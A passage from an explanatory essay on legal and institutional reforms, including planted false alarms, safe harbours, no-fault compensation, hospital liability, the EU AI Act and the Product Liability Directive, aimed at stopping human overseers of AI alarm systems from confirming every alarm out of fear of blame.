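Planted weapons mainly test for misses, however, so a screener could pass by stopping every bag. To test for deference, a hospital would have to plant false alarms, such as old scans that the AI flagged but that later proved clear. Ten would be enough, because an overseer who is right 80% of the time has a 97% chance of clearing at least six, while one who confirms everything will clear none. Because the overseer can't tell which alarms are planted, the results reflect their fear of blame as well as their skill.

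The software would have to reveal each planted case before anyone acted on it, and the tests would take time away from real patients. Overseers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. The method works for images and files, but not for bail hearings, which require a real defendant.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects professionals from liability if they meet a stated condition, such as following a guideline or recording their reasons. It can change overseers' behaviour even if it doesn't protect them every time. If it removed the penalty of 18 units in three cases out of ten, the expected penalty would be 12.6 units, and an overseer who is right 80% of the time would go back to dismissing alarms that look false. One who is right 70% of the time would need it to remove the penalty in about eight cases out of ten.

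US malpractice law has moved slightly in this direction. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of legal principles courts often cite, has approved a revised standard for medical malpractice. *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Sharma, McKenna and Brenner, 2025) explains that courts have traditionally judged doctors by what is customary in their specialty. Under the new standard, doctors are expected to have the skill and knowledge of competent providers in similar circumstances, and courts can give more weight to scientific evidence and guidelines. Doctors can use the fact that they followed a guideline as a defence, but departing from one is not necessarily negligent.

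The revised standard can therefore help a doctor who skips a scan that most colleagues order defensively, if the evidence supports that decision. One guideline that protects such doctors, mentioned by Sharma and colleagues, tells them not to order imaging for ordinary acute sinusitis unless they suspect a complication or another diagnosis.

Whether a safe harbour helps an overseer dismiss alarms therefore depends on what the guideline recommends. "Send every flagged scan to a second reader" protects only those who confirm alarms. A guideline that let a radiologist clear a flagged scan after identifying the calcium would protect dismissals too. A rule that rewards written reasons could also discourage dismissals, because the paperwork makes them more work.

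Sharma and colleagues, who are ear, nose and throat specialists, hope the new standard will reduce defensive medicine, but they have no data on its effects yet. Their figures on existing lawsuits suggest why doctors may remain afraid of losing in court even when they know they will probably win. In 79 court proceedings from 2018 to 2024, nearly 88% of jury verdicts favoured the doctor, but patients who won received $7.43 million on average.

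### No-fault compensation and protected reporting

In New Zealand, patients injured by medical treatment claim from a public scheme and generally can't sue the doctor for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays for avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence. A lawsuit combines paying the victim with punishing the person who made the mistake, and schemes like these separate the two.

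If fear of lawsuits accounted for the whole penalty of 18, no-fault compensation would return the overseer's threshold to 10% without anyone having to find false alarms. Overseers could still face complaints, professional discipline and guilt. No-fault compensation also does little for people who lose time or sleep to a false alarm, since neither usually counts as an injury. The closest evidence on how immunity affects testing comes from US military hospitals, where Frakes and Gruber found that patients who could not sue were tested less, with no clear harm to their health.

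NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty from the regulator, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Under a similar system, overseers could report alarms that they confirmed against their own judgement. Those reports would record what the overseer believed at the time, which ordinary case files don't. But people choose what to report, so the reports couldn't show how common deference is. Protection from a regulator also wouldn't stop a patient from suing.

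### Moving liability to hospitals and AI makers

A hospital can spread the cost of a rare miss over thousands of patients. It can also choose a better AI or hire more radiologists, which an individual overseer can't do. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) argues that holding hospitals liable encourages them to vet and monitor their AI and gives patients a defendant who can pay. But liability might also lead hospitals to avoid useful AI or spend too much on monitoring it.

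Iong would extend liability to organisations as AI becomes more autonomous, but would keep doctors primarily responsible when AI only assists them. An alarm that a radiologist must confirm or dismiss only assists, so the radiologist would still be primarily responsible under this proposal.

Even full hospital liability wouldn't by itself correct the imbalance. A hospital that loses 27 units for a miss and 1 for a false alarm has the same 3.6% threshold as the frightened overseer, and it can order its staff to confirm every alarm. Banks that fear fines for missed money launderers have the same incentive to report too much. A hospital that charges for each scan may also profit from needless ones, whereas a hospital with a fixed budget pays for them.

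### Whether protection makes overseers careless

The standard objection to safe harbours and no-fault schemes is that people who can't be blamed stop taking care. This could happen in the running example. Suppose that reading a case takes 0.2 units of effort, and that without penalties the overseer feels only 40% of the harm they cause, for misses and false alarms alike. Reading then saves them about 0.16 units per alarm, which is less than the effort, so they stop reading. They know that 15.5% of alarms are real, and their threshold for confirming is still 10%, so they confirm every alarm, just as they do under unequal blame.

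Balanced penalties avoid this problem. With a penalty of 18 units for a miss and 2 for a confirmed false alarm, reading saves the same overseer about 0.95 units per alarm, so they go back to reading. Protection from blame is therefore safest for people who care about the outcome anyway. A doctor with a patient in the next room may care, but a contractor who reviews hundreds of anonymous accounts a day may not. An organisation that protects its overseers from blame for individual errors could still use audits or planted cases to check that they read.

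### The law in December 2026

None of the three main legal changes in Europe and the United States sets separate penalties for an overseer's misses and false alarms:

| Legal change | Status | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific penalty | No specific penalty, but a double check for some biometric matches |
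| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 | AI makers pay for injuries if the product is defective | AI makers pay only if the false alarm leads to injury or other listed damage |
| American Law Institute's malpractice standard | Approved, but not binding on courts | Following a guideline can be a defence | The same defence |

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement because technical standards were late. It now applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, which include medical devices such as bleed detectors. Older systems are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly,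 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to support their learning, even though overseers need to know how often alarms are false.

Article 14 names over-reliance on AI as a danger but doesn't mention fear of blame. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this may encourage AI makers to design systems that people correct too often. The resulting errors would harm the organisation that uses the AI and the people it makes decisions about. An overseer warned under the Act not to trust alarms too much could still face a malpractice suit for trusting them too little. These opposing pressures are unlikely to cancel out, because a warning in a user manual is much weaker than the threat of being sued.

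One part of Article 14 treats false alarms differently. If a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, according to the European Commission's text. The law may waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum. In the running example, requiring two independent overseers to judge a case a threat would cut the false alarms acted on from 196 to about 39, but raise misses from 36 to about 65. Total harm would rise from 520 units to about 622. The rule reduces total harm only if a miss is less than about 5.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, which may be true where a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

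Two overseers may also leave the decision to each other. Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers and found a risk that having two would diffuse responsibility.

It isn't yet clear how regulators will decide whether oversight is effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of how well oversight works. A checklist might include whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. A system could pass both items even if its overseer confirms every alarm out of fear. Planting false alarms would test the oversight more directly.

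The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the old product liability rules and treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. When courts decide whether a product meant to prevent damage is defective, they must take into account any failure to prevent it, such as a bleed detector missing a bleed.

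The directive covers harm from false alarms less well than harm from misses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A patient injured in an operation that followed a false alarm could have a claim, but the directive doesn't cover lost liberty or wasted time. It could give AI makers a reason to make their alarms more sensitive, since misses are more likely than false alarms to lead to claims.

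The directive doesn't protect an overseer who dismisses a correct alarm. Because the AI worked, the patient will usually have a claim only against the doctor or hospital, under national law. A patient could argue that the product was unsafe because so many of its alarms were false that doctors predictably ignored it, but no court has had a chance to consider that argument under the new rules. If the AI was defective and the overseer also made a mistake, the maker still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from others under national law.

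### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

All of these reforms assume that an individual overseer is worth keeping. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight gives flawed algorithms a legitimacy they haven't earned. People often can't provide the oversight the policy expects, but their presence reassures the public. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the frontline worker.

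Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Second, the public would have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

In the running example, an honest justification might succeed even if overseers confirmed every alarm, because using the AI would still do less harm than not using it. But the agency would have to defend acting on all 980 false alarms, and it couldn't present the human review as a safeguard.

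Governments still mostly rely on individual overseers. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as the default answer in recent US policy, including the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and new state laws.

The best reply to Green is that no institution can foresee every failure when it approves a system. A review before launch measures average performance, whereas an overseer sees the individual case. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists better judgement of single or unusual cases as one of the hopes for human oversight. Call workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the risk tool when a software fault had produced the wrong score, which gives that hope some support.

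Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's criticism, including the warning that overseers could become scapegoats. They respond by adding layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects individual outputs, developers watch for patterns of error across many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules.

This reply works only if overseers are free to act on what they see. The hotline workers used their own evidence, but an overseer who confirms every alarm out of fear would also confirm the faulty ones. Green's first stage could require an agency to show that its overseers do not do this. The agency could plant false alarms in a trial before launch, publish how many the overseers dismissed, and commit in advance to what it would do if they dismissed none.
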